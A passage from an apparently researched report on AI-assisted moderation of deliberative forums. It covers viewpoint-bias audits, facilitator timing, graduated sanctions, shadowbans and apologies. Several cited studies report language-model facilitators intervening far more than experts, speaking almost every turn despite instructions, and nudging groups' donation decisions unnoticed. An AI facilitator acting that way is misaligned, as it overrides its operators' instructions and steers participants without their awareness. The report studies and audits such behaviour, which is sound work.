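where H is −1 if the post comes from the other side and 0 otherwise, V is −1 if it is toxic and 0 otherwise, and ε is a random element. The weight α, between 0 and 1, says how much readers mind opposing views compared with toxicity. At α = 0.7, a civil post from the other side costs the reader 0.7, while a toxic post from their own side costs only 0.3.

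Removing toxic posts can discourage civil people with minority opinions from writing, even when moderators treat everyone alike. The remaining posts reach more readers, and these extra readers are mostly friendly to majority authors but mostly hostile to minority authors. If the groups are unequal enough in size and dislike each other enough, minority authors expect more abuse and write less.

This result is theoretical and assumes that some people are always toxic and others never are. That assumption fits badly with the experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which a hard quiz made ordinary people more likely to troll. Still, operators can check for the effect by tracking how often minority-view participants post before and after a change in moderation. Bao and Liu also warn that users may report unpopular posts as toxic, which could lead to sanctions for posts the majority merely dislikes.

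### The opinion-swap audit

Operators can test an AI moderator for viewpoint bias by giving it pairs of comments that are identical except for the opinion or the target. If it removes one comment and keeps the other, conduct can't explain the difference. *Poli-Bias* did this with countries, and Hartmann and colleagues included 34 neutral pairs in their audit of commercial moderation services, changing only the group named. A forum can adapt the method as follows:

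1. Collect comments from the forum's own discussions, including legitimate, borderline and abusive ones, from people on both sides of an issue.
2. Write a second version of each that reverses the opinion or the target and changes nothing else. If the comment replies to another, adapt that one too.
3. Ask people from both sides whether the versions are equally rude and equally plausible, without showing them the moderator's decisions. Drop the pairs that fail.
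4. Submit every comment separately, in random order, with the same model, policy prompt and threshold that the forum uses. Don't mention the audit or the auditor's politics, since models may adapt to either.
5. Count the pairs in which the moderator removed only the minority version and those in which it removed only the majority version.

The gap is the difference between these two counts, divided by the number of pairs. Suppose a forum is discussing whether to close a street to cars, and most participants favour closing it. The ten invented pairs below give the opponent's wording first, with the supporter's in parentheses.

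| Comment | Opponent's version | Supporter's version |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who wants the street closed (open) is an idiot. | Removed | Removed |
| People who want it closed (open) are vermin. | Removed | Removed |
| Only a fool would close it (keep it open). | Removed | Kept |
| If you want it closed (open), you can't have read the plan. | Removed | Kept |
| I'm sick of the people who want it closed (open). | Removed | Kept |
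| If you want it closed (open), move somewhere else. | Kept | Removed |
| Anyone who votes to close it (keep it open) should be ashamed. | Kept | Kept |
| What evidence is there that closing it (keeping it open) helps shops? | Kept | Kept |
| My mother needs it to stay open (to close). | Kept | Kept |
| I'd vote to keep it open (close it) tomorrow. | Kept | Kept |

The moderator removed five of the opponent's ten comments and three of the supporter's ten. It removed only the opponent's version in three pairs and only the supporter's in one, so the gap in removal rates is (3 − 1) / 10, or 20 percentage points.

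That looks bad, but it could easily be chance. If *b* and *c* are the two counts and *n* is the number of pairs, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The standard error here is √3.6 / 10, or about 0.19 (19 points). The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from −17 to +57 points, so the true gap could be large, zero or in the other direction.

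The formula is rough for so few pairs, but an exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. The six pairs in which both versions got the same decision don't show which side the moderator favours. If it favours neither, each of the other four pairs is like a coin toss, and four tosses split three to one or more unevenly 62.5% of the time. All four tosses land the same way 12.5% of the time, so no result from these four pairs could have been convincing, even if all four had gone against the opponents.

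With 400 pairs in the same proportions, the counts would be 120 and 40, and the interval would shrink to between 14 and 26 points. Smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from zero. Counts of 24 and 12 among 400 pairs give a gap of 3 points, with an interval from about 0.1 to 5.9. These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, which 400 variations on one insult would not be. The forum should report the number of pairs and the interval along with the gap. It should also give separate results for legitimate and abusive comments, because a moderator that wrongly removes one side's arguments needs a different correction from one that tolerates abuse of that side.

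Operators should repeat the audit for each important disagreement and each language in the forum. A model that treats both sides fairly in a dispute about cars may not do so in one about immigration. In Barmettler's study, one model gave consistent answers across languages only 50% of the time, while another did so 98% of the time.

Some comments can't be swapped fairly, because reversing a factual claim may make it false, and an insult can be much worse when aimed at a group with a history of persecution. The audit also keeps the wording fixed, so it can't detect a bias against the way one side usually argues. It doesn't test users' flags either, which may have caused much of the imbalance on Ravelry. To check those, the operator can draw a random sample of comments that nobody flagged, hide the commenters' names, and have reviewers from both sides look for violations the forum missed.

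If the audit finds a gap, the operator can start with the pairs that got different decisions. In the example, three of the four contain mild rudeness that the policy may not clearly allow or forbid, so the first step is to state in the prompt whether it is allowed. It may also help to have the model assess a comment's tone separately from what it says about a group. *Beyond Hate* (2026) found that training models on separate labels for the two made their errors more balanced, though it tested memes, not arguments. After any change, the operator should repeat the audit with new pairs, because a prompt adjusted to fix the old ones may not work on other comments.

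## When an AI facilitator should step in

When software flags someone who may or may not be acting in bad faith, an AI facilitator can first try to help the discussion without punishing anyone. It can ask for a reason, restate a point, bring the discussion back to its topic or invite others to speak. But needless interruptions annoy people, and an AI takes sides if it questions only dissenters, however politely.

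### Four moves

Most of the evidence comes from discussions without known trolls, so the effects on trolls described here are inferred from what the facilitator asks people to do in each move.

When the AI asks for a reason, it gives a clumsy participant a second chance. Someone who wrote "this plan is a joke" may explain that the last bus would leave before their shift ends. A troll has to either make up a reason, which others can then answer, or visibly fail to give one. But the question also gives the troll attention, which may be what they want, so the AI should ask only once and about something specific.

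Language models produce a friendly tone more easily than a useful question. *It Is Not Only the Negative that Deserves Attention!* (Jundi, Vecchi and colleagues, 2025) compares professional moderators' replies on Regulation Room, a site where Americans commented on proposed federal rules, with replies that Llama 3 wrote from instructions based on the moderators' guidelines. Raters who saw one reply at a time scored the model higher on every quality, including clarity and neutrality, but raters who saw both replies to the same comment slightly preferred the professionals'. The researchers suspect that the model's high scores reflected form more than content.

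Restating a point helps people whose wording hides what they mean: "You're worried that ambulances will take longer. Is that right?" It also helps with flooding, because the AI can combine ten posts into one point so that nobody has to answer all ten. When a provocateur posts an insult, the AI can leave it out and restate only the claim, if there is one. The AI risks building a respectable argument out of something the person never meant, so it should ask the person to confirm the restatement and shouldn't invent a claim where it finds none.

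When an AI facilitator steers the discussion back to the topic, it takes away a derailer's audience, and people who have merely wandered off probably won't mind. But a dissenter who believes the organisers left out the real issue will mind a great deal, because the AI is enforcing the agenda they object to. Before redirecting them, the AI should ask how their point connects to the question, and offer a separate thread if the connection is weak.

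Inviting others to speak can reduce a dominant person's share of the discussion without accusing them of anything. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups, each of which had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each of the five decision makers in a group knew only some of the facts, so they had to share what they knew. In some groups, GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and often called on people by name. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of the groups without a facilitator and 47% of those with an untrained human one. But the groups with an AI facilitator didn't choose better. They picked the best city 23% of the time, compared with 31% for the groups without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

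If one dissenter faces many opponents, a general invitation to speak may just bring in more opponents. The AI could instead ask whether anyone sees merit in the unpopular view, or it could supply the missing arguments itself. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes ten-minute group chats about AI in healthcare in which a bot introduced arguments that nobody had raised. This broadened the range of arguments, even when participants knew the bot was an AI. Such a bot might help a lone dissenter, but it would be joining the argument, which the guidelines for Deliberative Polling forbid human moderators to do.

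### Models step in too often

Even a helpful intervention can disrupt a discussion if it comes at the wrong moment. For *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, published in July 2026, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos divided online and spoken discussions into excerpts of six comments, keeping 721 after they dropped malformed ones. They asked ten researchers with expertise in computational social science whether a facilitator should step in at any point, either to encourage something good or to discourage something bad. Six open language models answered the same question using the same guidelines.

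Most of the experts left most excerpts alone, and they were more certain when they judged that no help was needed. The models chose to step in much more often, especially to encourage people. For 36 excerpts, none of the experts had given the models' majority answer. In the five most extreme cases, the participants were telling stories or describing their own perspectives. The experts saw no need to step in, but the models may have treated these excerpts as chances to praise someone.

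Too much praise can make an AI facilitator seem to take sides in a forum on a disputed question. If it thanks one resident for her story and ignores the next, the second resident may reasonably conclude that it prefers the first resident's opinion.

The study doesn't establish when a facilitator should step in. The experts had training for the task but weren't necessarily practising facilitators, and six comments are too few to show that someone has been asking the same question all week. Experienced moderators also disagree. *PerspectiveMod* (Vecchi, Falk and colleagues, 2025) asked five of them which of 225 comments needed a moderator. They chose fewer than 30%, but their agreement on which ones was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.055). With trained crowdworkers' answers included, 92% of judgements favoured intervening when one commenter accused another of "stubbornly insisting"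 that an insult wasn't an insult. The judges split evenly on a curt but substantive reply that began "I'm not quoting. I'm expanding".

Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos also set a more objective task, in which each system had to predict whether the facilitator would speak next in records of real discussions. They compared the six language models with versions of ModernBERT, a small classifier that they trained on such records. The table shows three of the language models, which made different kinds of errors.

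| System | Predicted interventions that really happened | Real interventions that it predicted |
|---|---:|---:|
| ModernBERT (trained) | 40% | 56% |
| Llama 8B | 31% | 68% |
| OLMo 7B | 32% | 99% |
| Qwen 32B | 24% | 11% |

OLMo predicted an intervention almost every time, while Qwen rarely did. ModernBERT was more balanced. Its F1 for predicting interventions was almost the same as OLMo's (0.478 against 0.476), but its F1 for recognising when facilitators stayed silent was much higher (0.61 against 0.01).

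Even so, three in five of the interventions it predicted didn't happen. Some of those may have been moments when a facilitator could reasonably have spoken. The language models were fairly small and had generic prompts, so a leading model with better instructions may do better.

One recent attempt to write better instructions looks promising. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), an AI system wrote its own rules from recorded discussions and participants' feedback, and a second model judged whether each revision improved the facilitator's decisions. The first version of this judge gave judgments that matched people's poorly, which led to a rule that the facilitator should speak at regular intervals, though no human rater had endorsed this. After the researchers corrected the judge, the system produced 53 rules, including staying silent during a rapid exchange,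 letting participants answer each other's questions, and waiting longer after a controversial claim. When the facilitator does speak, it should preferably ask one person one question.

In live discussions with 462 new participants, this facilitator took 25% fewer turns than facilitators with hand-written prompts had taken with 432 earlier participants. The new participants also reported less friction, 1.42 on a five-point scale compared with 1.60. The new rules may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two versions and the later participants began with lower expectations of AI facilitation. The rule about controversial claims is still good for dissenters, because it gives other participants a chance to answer a claim before the AI treats it as a problem.

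### How a facilitator can steer a group

A facilitator with good timing may still influence what the group decides. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 879 people in groups of three. In each of three rounds, a group spent five minutes discussing how to divide money among three charities, and each member proposed a division before and after. Their final proposals helped determine where $7,200 of real donations went, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence.

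The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three language models. The second, with 675, compared unfacilitated discussion with discussion facilitated by either of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version mainly summarised, while the other looked for six kinds of problem and had a response for each, such as inviting a quiet member to speak when others dominated.

Neither the summariser nor the troubleshooter significantly improved consensus. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by an average of 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the troubleshooter. At least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in complete agreement, so the AI had little room to improve on them.

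Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said it had made sure everyone was heard. The transcripts don't support this. Turns were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and people took slightly fewer of them (14 per round instead of 15). Participants also rated how heard they felt immediately after each round, and these scores were no higher with an AI (4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.5 without one). They reported a sense of inclusion mainly when explaining why they preferred the facilitator.

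The facilitators also changed where some of the money went. Groups with the troubleshooter gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than unfacilitated groups did, and groups with the summariser gave 3.8 points less. The transcripts suggest that one reason is that the AI repeated participants' unusual proposals, which made them more prominent and perhaps more respectable. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so others should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact figures. But the explanation is plausible, and it doesn't require the model to be politically biased.

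An AI that confronts a dissenter has the same kind of influence, but directs it at one person. Suppose two members of a group want to give most of the money to one charity and the third objects. If the AI sums up the majority's proposal and asks only the third member for reasons, it makes the majority's view the default. If it keeps repeating the objection, it may push the group the other way, and repeating a troll's absurd proposal could have the same effect. The AI would be fairer if it asked both sides the same question and stated each position once.

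The troubleshooter's most common diagnosis was that a group had agreed too quickly or without giving reasons. It usually responded by asking whether everyone really agreed, which puts the burden on the majority and gives a hesitant dissenter a chance to speak.

To detect whether the AI is steering a group, operators should compare the decisions of groups with and without it, and count how often it asks people on each side to justify themselves. They can also use the opinion-swap audit to check whether the AI questions one version of a comment but not the other. Satisfaction surveys won't reveal steering, because participants liked the facilitators that shifted their decisions.

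An AI facilitator shouldn't assume that people with extreme opinions won't respond to facilitation. *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper from Stanford, tested a system that drafts consensus statements for participants to vote on, a little like the Habermas Machine, and also suggests what they should discuss next. Participants preferred the facilitated conversations and their outcomes, and the effects were strongest among those who had started with the most extreme views.

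### Trolls in simulated discussions

No published experiment seems to have put trolls among human participants and tested whether an AI facilitator could handle them. The timing study and the charity experiments didn't plant troublemakers. Cheng and colleagues planted troll comments in their experiment, but it had no facilitator.

*Scalable Evaluation of Online Facilitation Strategies via Synthetic Simulation of Discussions* (Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos, 2025) tested facilitation strategies in simulated discussions where every participant was a language model. Some were instructed to act as trolls, and others played neutral or community-minded users. Language models also rated the toxicity of each comment from 1 to 5.

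Toxicity started at about 2.2 without a facilitator and was 0.2 to 0.5 points lower with one. Detailed guidelines written for human facilitators did little better than a basic instruction to keep the discussion civil, although two sets reduced toxicity faster as the discussion went on.

This is weak evidence about human trolls, because a simulated troll has no motive beyond its prompt. The researchers had to instruct the other simulated users to react to toxic comments, and when they removed that instruction, the trolls had less effect on those users. The facilitators spoke at almost every opportunity, despite instructions to speak only when necessary. The simulated users tolerated this, but people would probably have become irritated and more hostile.

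Simulations are good for finding faults in a facilitator before it is used with real people. An operator who sees it interrupt after every comment can easily fix the prompt. But a fall in simulated toxicity doesn't show that the facilitator will calm a real troll or leave a real dissenter alone.

### A rule for stepping in

Since experienced moderators disagree about when to step in, an AI can't learn the right moment just by copying them. A forum's organisers can instead decide how bad each kind of mistake would be. The rule needs three quantities:

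- *p* is the probability that the participants won't sort out the problem themselves in the next few comments.
- *W* is the cost of waiting if they don't, such as wasted time, a worse quarrel or somebody leaving.
- *I* is the cost of interrupting if they would have managed alone, such as irritation or pressure on a dissenter.

The AI should step in when the expected cost of waiting is greater than the expected cost of interrupting:

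p × W > (1 − p) × I

Equivalently, p must be greater than I / (I + W). The values of I and W below are invented, and only their ratio matters.

| Possible intervention | *I* | *W* | Step in if *p* is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asking the whole group a question when the discussion has stalled | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Asking the only dissenter, by name, to explain themselves | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Calming a quarrel that may drive somebody out of the forum | 1 | 9 | 10% |

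Under this rule, a software warning may also justify very little. If only about 12% of a derailment forecaster's alerts are right, as in the earlier example, acting on one is justified only if waiting would do more than seven times as much harm as interrupting. A light question to the group might pass this test when a serious quarrel is possible, but a challenge to one person usually wouldn't.

*W* also depends on the forum. In a thread that stays open for a week, waiting for another reply does almost no harm and often shows whether the AI is needed. In a one-hour video meeting, a few wasted minutes matter. The rule doesn't apply to threats and direct attacks on participants, which call for immediate moderation.

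The AI's estimate of *p* will be rough, so operators should test it on old threads. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 80% of the problems it gave an 80% chance of continuing will have continued.

Suppose that Ana is the only opponent still posting in the forum on whether to close a street to cars. She asks for evidence that shops would benefit. Ben, a supporter, links to a study of a similar street where sales rose. Ana replies that the study proves nothing and asks for evidence again.

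Ana may be sealioning, or she may have a good objection that she hasn't spelled out. Ben can easily ask her which, so suppose the AI estimates a 40% chance that they won't sort it out themselves. With the values in the second row of the table, the threshold for challenging Ana by name is 75%, so the AI stays silent.

Ben asks what is wrong with the study. If Ana answers that it covered only cafés, while this street has a garage and a hardware shop, the AI still doesn't need to step in. Stepping in earlier would have made her look obstructive just before she made a useful point.

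Suppose Ana then ignores Ben's question and asks for evidence a third time. The AI raises its estimate to 80%. Waiting also does more harm now, because Ben and others are repeating themselves, so *W* rises from 1 to 2. The threshold falls to 3 / (3 + 2), or 60%, and the AI steps in. It might write: "Ben linked a study and asked what is wrong with it. Ana, what evidence would you find convincing? And what evidence would change the minds of those who want the street closed?"

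That is one more question than Liu and colleagues' facilitator would normally ask, but without it the only opponent would also be the only person who had to justify herself. If Ana is sincere, she can answer, however bluntly. If she just repeats her demand, the AI should stop asking and pass the thread to a human moderator, who can see that she ignored a clear and fair request and decide whether to give her a formal warning.

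## Warnings, sanctions and the way back into the discussion

When a participant ignores a fair request, a moderator has to decide whether to sanction them, and how severely. One approach is to start with a private notice and escalate only if the person carries on, with exclusion as the last step. Srinivasan and colleagues draw on a 2011 guide by Kiesler and colleagues that recommends graduated sanctions, along with wording that lets people save face, such as "you might not have known about this rule". Starting with a mild sanction limits the harm when the moderator is wrong. Each step also gives the participant another chance for norm repair, and their response gives the moderator more evidence.

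### The ladder

The requirements below follow from how often detectors are wrong and how much harm each mistake would do.

| Sanction | Evidence needed | May an AI apply it alone? | What the response may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private notice** | One apparent breach that the notice can point to | Yes | A sincere person usually changes something or disputes the point. A troll carries on. |
| **Request to rephrase** | Particular words that break a rule | Yes, if the person can refuse and have a human decide | A sincere person keeps the point and drops the insult. A troll finds another insult. |
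| **Removal of one comment** | A clear breach of a written rule | Only for comments that nearly all reviewers would remove, such as threats or identical copies | A sincere person makes the point again within the rules, or appeals. A troll repeats the breach. |
| **Slower posting** | Repetition that continues after a request to stop | Yes, for a short time, under a numerical limit that applies to everyone | A sincere person saves their posts for arguments. A troll uses them for more of the same. |
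| **Temporary suspension** | Several breaches confirmed by a human, at least one of them after a warning | No, except to hold threatening posts until a human looks | A sincere person may come back and behave differently. A troll resumes. |
| **Exclusion** | Confirmed breaches that resume after a suspension, or one grave act, such as a credible threat | No | Very little, because the person can no longer show that they have changed. |

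A moderator should skip the lower steps for threats and serious harassment, since the target shouldn't have to wait while the offender gets more chances.

Some evidence suggests that asking people to rephrase works. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) cites a large randomised trial on Twitter in which the software prompted people to reconsider offensive replies. People who were prompted sent fewer offensive replies, both at the time and later.

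The case for slower posting rests more on reasoning. Limiting how often someone can post suits flooding and sealioning, where most of the harm comes from volume, and it leaves every argument visible. But it is hardest on a lone dissenter who has ten opponents to answer, so the limit should exempt one reply to each direct question.

An ignored warning is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 18 trolls and 49 sincere people. Suppose the moderator warns them all, and 80% of the sincere people comply but only 20% of the trolls do. About 14 trolls and 10 sincere people will carry on, so about four in ten of those who ignored the warning are sincere. If a second warning has the same compliance rates, about 12 trolls and two sincere people will remain. However, someone who thinks the rule is unjust will probably refuse both times. If half of the 10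 sincere people refuse again, they will make up about 30% of those remaining. A human should therefore read what the remaining people have said before imposing anything more severe.

### What removing a comment does

People often behave better after a moderator removes their comment, but they might have calmed down anyway. Srinivasan and colleagues found a way to separate the effect of removal from this calming down on r/ChangeMyView. In about 40% of cases, moderators took more than two hours to remove a comment, and some users kept posting in the meantime. The researchers compared each user's last comment before the removal with their first one after it. They compared this change with the change over the same period in a similar user whose offending comment was still up.

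Removing a comment made its author's next comment less likely to break a rule, both in the same thread (1,139 matched pairs) and in other threads (775 pairs). It had no demonstrable effect on swearing or persuasiveness. A simpler before-and-after comparison had suggested improvements in both, so an operator who relies on that kind of comparison may credit moderation with changes that would have happened anyway.

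The method covers only one comment after the removal, and only from people who stayed. People who had comments removed left the community somewhat more often than other members, and nobody knows how many of them would have become useful participants.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied sanctions on Facebook over a longer period. They analysed 412 million comments that adults in the United States posted between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned the people who posted them. Comments just below and just above a threshold are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in what the commenters do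 next is probably an effect of the sanction.

First-time offenders whose comments fell just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted over the next week. Deletion reduced this by about 0.12, roughly half, and the effect lasted for at least 28 days. People also posted 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, from a base of 13, but this effect faded. This is encouraging for dissenters because it suggests that people broke the rules less but kept participating. In threads with up to 20 comments, deletion also reduced violations by other participants.

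However, the study counted only the violations that Facebook's systems caught, so some people may just have learned to avoid detection. A rule against inciting violence is also much clearer than a rule against ignoring answers.

### Suspension and exclusion

The Facebook study can't show whether suspension adds anything to deleting comments. Facebook deleted repeat offenders' comments and suspended them from posting for 24 hours, but the study had no comparable group whose comments were deleted without a suspension. Over 28 days, deletion and suspension together reduced later violations by 0.28 per person among repeat offenders, compared with 0.19 for deletion and a warning among first-time offenders. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether the two effects differ.

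*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) found that Wikipedia users were much more likely to leave if administrators had temporarily blocked them, especially in their first months. Srinivasan and colleagues, summarizing that research, add that how fair users thought the block was also mattered to what they did afterwards. A moderator therefore shouldn't treat a newcomer's departure as proof of bad faith, and should be slower to suspend newcomers than regulars who know the rules. In a one-hour meeting, a mute should last only a few minutes.

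Exclusion may also make some people angrier. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) found that some users became more toxic after a mass ban on Reddit, though the vast majority of them didn't post more. This risk is a weak reason to keep someone who is driving others out.

### Hidden sanctions

A shadowban reduces a user's visibility without notice. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) describes four types. In a ghost ban, only the author can see the post. The other three remove a post from search results, remove it from search suggestions, or rank it lower.

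Secret sanctions appeal to moderators because trolls can go on posting where nobody else sees them, without realising that they need a new account. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that platforms hold a related belief, that openness helps bad actors manipulate moderation systems.

There is little evidence that hiding content improves anyone's behaviour. On Facebook, it had no significant effect on later violations by the people whose content was hidden. Grüning and Katsaros tested hiding in two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. In the first, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after someone had reported them, which reduced views of such comments by 12%. In the second, it scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. People did not visit more, post more or write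 less offensive content in either trial.

The Nextdoor trials are only indirect evidence about shadowbans because they randomised readers. An author's own group didn't determine who saw their posts, so the trials can't show how authors react to being hidden. The researchers suspect that deletion worked on Facebook because the author received a warning, and they recommend telling authors when a platform hides their content. Their explanation is plausible, but deletion is also a harsher sanction, and Facebook applied it to comments with higher scores.

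Even if shadowbans worked, they would be a poor fit for a deliberative forum. A person who doesn't know about a sanction can't correct the breach or dispute the decision. The moderator can't learn from the person's response whether they are sincere, because a sincere participant and a troll will both keep posting as before. Other participants may think that a hidden opponent had no answer to their argument, when they never saw the answer.

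Secret sanctions also make people who haven't been sanctioned suspicious. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey in which users most often diagnosed their own shadowban from a drop in engagement (44%). Someone with an unpopular opinion may get few replies simply because few people agree with them, but if the forum is known to use shadowbans, they have good reason to wonder whether they have been shadowbanned.

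Bystanders also seem to care whether moderation is visible. *The Pin of Shame* (2025) describes an experiment by Sasse and Grossklags in which people judged it less fair to delete sexist content silently than to leave it up and argue against it. A forum can keep the details of its spam filter secret without hiding its sanctions. If it wants fewer people to see a comment, it can collapse the comment behind a visible label and tell the author.

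### Talking to people after a removal

A sanction may stop a behaviour without changing the person's mind. The chatbot experiment by Foote and colleagues tested whether a conversation could do more. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the researchers invited 7,393 Reddit users, each of whom had written a comment that moderators or their tools had removed and Perspective API had scored as toxic. They randomly divided the 893 who agreed between a control group that never chatted and groups assigned to different versions of the bot. The bots ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models.

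In the first wave, the bot quoted the removed comment and asked why the person had written it. Depending on the version, it then explained the problem, told stories about the harm such comments do, or appealed to the community's norms. Many people found this condescending. For the second wave, the researchers made the bot more casual and had it ask about online behaviour in general, such as whether the person had ever acted in ways they weren't proud of.

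| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invited people who agreed to take part | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

Hostility and self-reflection both came to 21% overall, but the figures differed greatly between waves. The gentler bot had better conversations, but the researchers had also changed the invitation, which may have attracted gentler people.

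Even the second wave's chats had no measurable effect on behaviour over the following month. The estimated effect on the chance of another removal was close to zero, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 8.5. A modest benefit is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

Foote and colleagues consider several explanations:

- People may have told the bot what they thought it, or the researchers, wanted to hear.
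- They may have meant it but failed to follow through. Many already knew that their behaviour was wrong, so making them aware of it wouldn't have helped much.
- They may have improved in ways the study didn't measure, such as being kinder.
- Some people may have improved while others got worse. The data give this little support, because neither hostility nor reflection in a conversation predicted a change in behaviour.
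- Those who reflected may rarely have been toxic in the first place, which left little to improve. The researchers find this explanation compelling, and it has partial support, since people with more toxic histories had more hostile conversations.

Using regressions, the researchers estimated that people in the control groups had a roughly 60% to 70% chance of having another comment removed within the month. These people had volunteered to talk about their behaviour, so a second breach within a month is poor evidence that someone is a troll.

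Some participants tried to troll the bot, but its replies stayed calm, and they soon got bored and left. A forum could therefore use a chatbot to spare human moderators some abuse. Foote and colleagues also suggest letting people reverse a ban through a good-faith conversation. That would be risky, because in their study what people told the bot didn't predict what they did next. It would be safer to let banned people back on a trial basis and judge them by their posts.

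### Apologies as a way back

Punishment can also draw attention away from the harm. Xiao, Jhaver and Salehi (2023), in *Addressing Interpersonal Harm in Online Gaming Communities*, interviewed 23 people from communities around the game Overwatch, including victims, offenders and moderators. They found that moderation led offenders to think about their penalty instead of the damage they had done, and did little for victims. As an alternative, they considered restorative justice, which tries to repair harm through communication between the people involved. In a victim-offender conference, for example, the two meet voluntarily with a facilitator to discuss what happened, who was affected and what would put it right.

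Doan and Seering (2025), in *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools*, turned a simple version of this into software. ApoloBot works on Discord, a chat platform where volunteers moderate communities called servers. It passes messages between people and leaves the judgements to them:

1. A moderator mutes the offender for a set time and tells the bot who the victim is.
2. The bot asks the victim privately whether they want an apology.
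3. If they do, the bot tells the offender that an appropriate apology could end the mute early.
4. The moderator reads the apology and decides whether the bot should pass it on.
5. If the victim accepts it, the moderator can lift the mute. If anyone refuses or time runs out, the mute stands.

Doan and Seering interviewed 16 moderators. Six installed the bot for four weeks, but only two used it, because the others had no suitable cases. One of the two, who ran a small gaming server, said people who had apologised got on normally again, whereas those given an ordinary mute tended to stay unfriendly. This is encouraging but very limited evidence, since the researchers didn't interview any victims or offenders.

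The moderators thought the bot would work best in medium-sized, sociable communities, for offences such as a joke that went too far. It seemed much less suitable for threats, or for servers where people ask one question and leave. One moderator worried about victims who sincerely ask for an apology and get silence or mockery. Another had to deal with a rumour that the bot was collecting everyone's messages.

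An apology makes sense when one participant has insulted another. It makes less sense for flooding, which has no single victim, and a forum should never ask anyone to apologise for an opinion. A troll can also use a language model to write a convincing apology in seconds. An accepted apology may justify ending a mute early, but a change in behaviour matters more.

### Eight demands for a source

Suppose a town forum is discussing a proposed homeless shelter. Martin, an opponent, asks eight times over three days, always politely, for sources showing that it won't increase crime. Other people link to police figures from a nearby town, a study of similar shelters and the operator's safety plan, but Martin never mentions any of them. When the AI facilitator asks what evidence would convince him, he ignores the question.

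Before anyone warns Martin for repeating his question, the moderator should check that the answers address it. If he asked about assaults and was given police figures that cover only burglaries, he may have a good reason to ask again.

The AI sends Martin a private notice that lists the three answers, summarises each in a sentence in case he missed them, and asks him to respond to one before he asks again. A sincere sceptic might write, "That shelter is outside the town. Ours would be next to a school." He is still opposed and still wants evidence, but he has taken account of an answer, so the moderator takes no further steps. "Those figures are useless, half of it never gets reported" would also be enough. A troll would post a ninth demand as though nobody had answered. If Martin doesn't reply, the moderator has learned nothing and should leave him alone.

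Before Martin's ninth demand appears, the AI asks him to rephrase it and say what is wrong with one of the answers. This gives a sceptic who overlooked the notice a second chance. A reply such as "Read them. Not convinced. Source?" could come from a troll or an impatient sceptic, so the AI should let it appear and ask a human to read the thread.

If Martin repeats the demand a tenth time, the human moderator may remove that comment as a repetition. His first demand should stay up, because it was a fair question and the answers to it are useful to everyone. After the removal, a sincere sceptic may complain that the forum is protecting the shelter's supporters, while a troll is more likely to post the demand again. If there is a complaint, the moderator should check whether any supporters have repeated their own demands without a sanction.

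**Slower posting.** After Martin's eleventh demand for a source, the moderator limits him to one post a day in this thread, plus one reply to each direct question. This will annoy him if he is a sceptic, but he can still make his case before the council decides. If he is a troll who keeps asking for a source every day, the others can easily ignore him.

**Temporary suspension** becomes reasonable only if Martin gets around the limit, for example by taking the same demand to every other thread. Even then, the moderator can start by suspending him from just those threads for a few days, leaving him free to discuss other subjects. Srinivasan and colleagues raise a similar idea, a temporary ban from the thread where the trouble began, because people whose comments had been removed broke the rules more often in that thread than elsewhere.

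Repeated demands for a source would hardly ever justify excluding a participant. Martin does little harm by posting politely once a day, and excluding him would silence an opponent of a decision that affects him. If he did something much worse, such as threatening another resident, the forum could exclude him from the discussion, but he should still be able to send the council his opinion of the shelter.

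## Explaining a sanction and allowing an appeal

A posting limit gives participants a reason to change only if they know which of their posts broke which rule. The notice that tells them this is called a statement of reasons. It should show sincere participants how to correct a breach and give those sanctioned by mistake enough information to appeal.

### What a notice should contain

A useful notice covers six things:

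- the act, meaning the exact comment or conduct and what the forum did about it
- the rule, quoted as the forum published it
- the evidence the moderator relied on
- the part AI played, such as flagging the comment, choosing the sanction or drafting the notice
- how long the sanction lasts and what would end it sooner
- how to contest it, who will decide and by when

Most details in a sanction notice let the person make a different objection. Someone who sees the rule can argue that it doesn't cover what they wrote. Someone who sees the evidence can reply that the answer they supposedly ignored didn't address their question. Someone who knows that software flagged the comment can ask whether it misread their dialect. The end date is useful for another reason, since a limit without one is effectively permanent for anyone too discouraged to ask when it ends.

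The notice should describe what the person did and leave out guesses about why.

### What people did after 11.8 million removal notices

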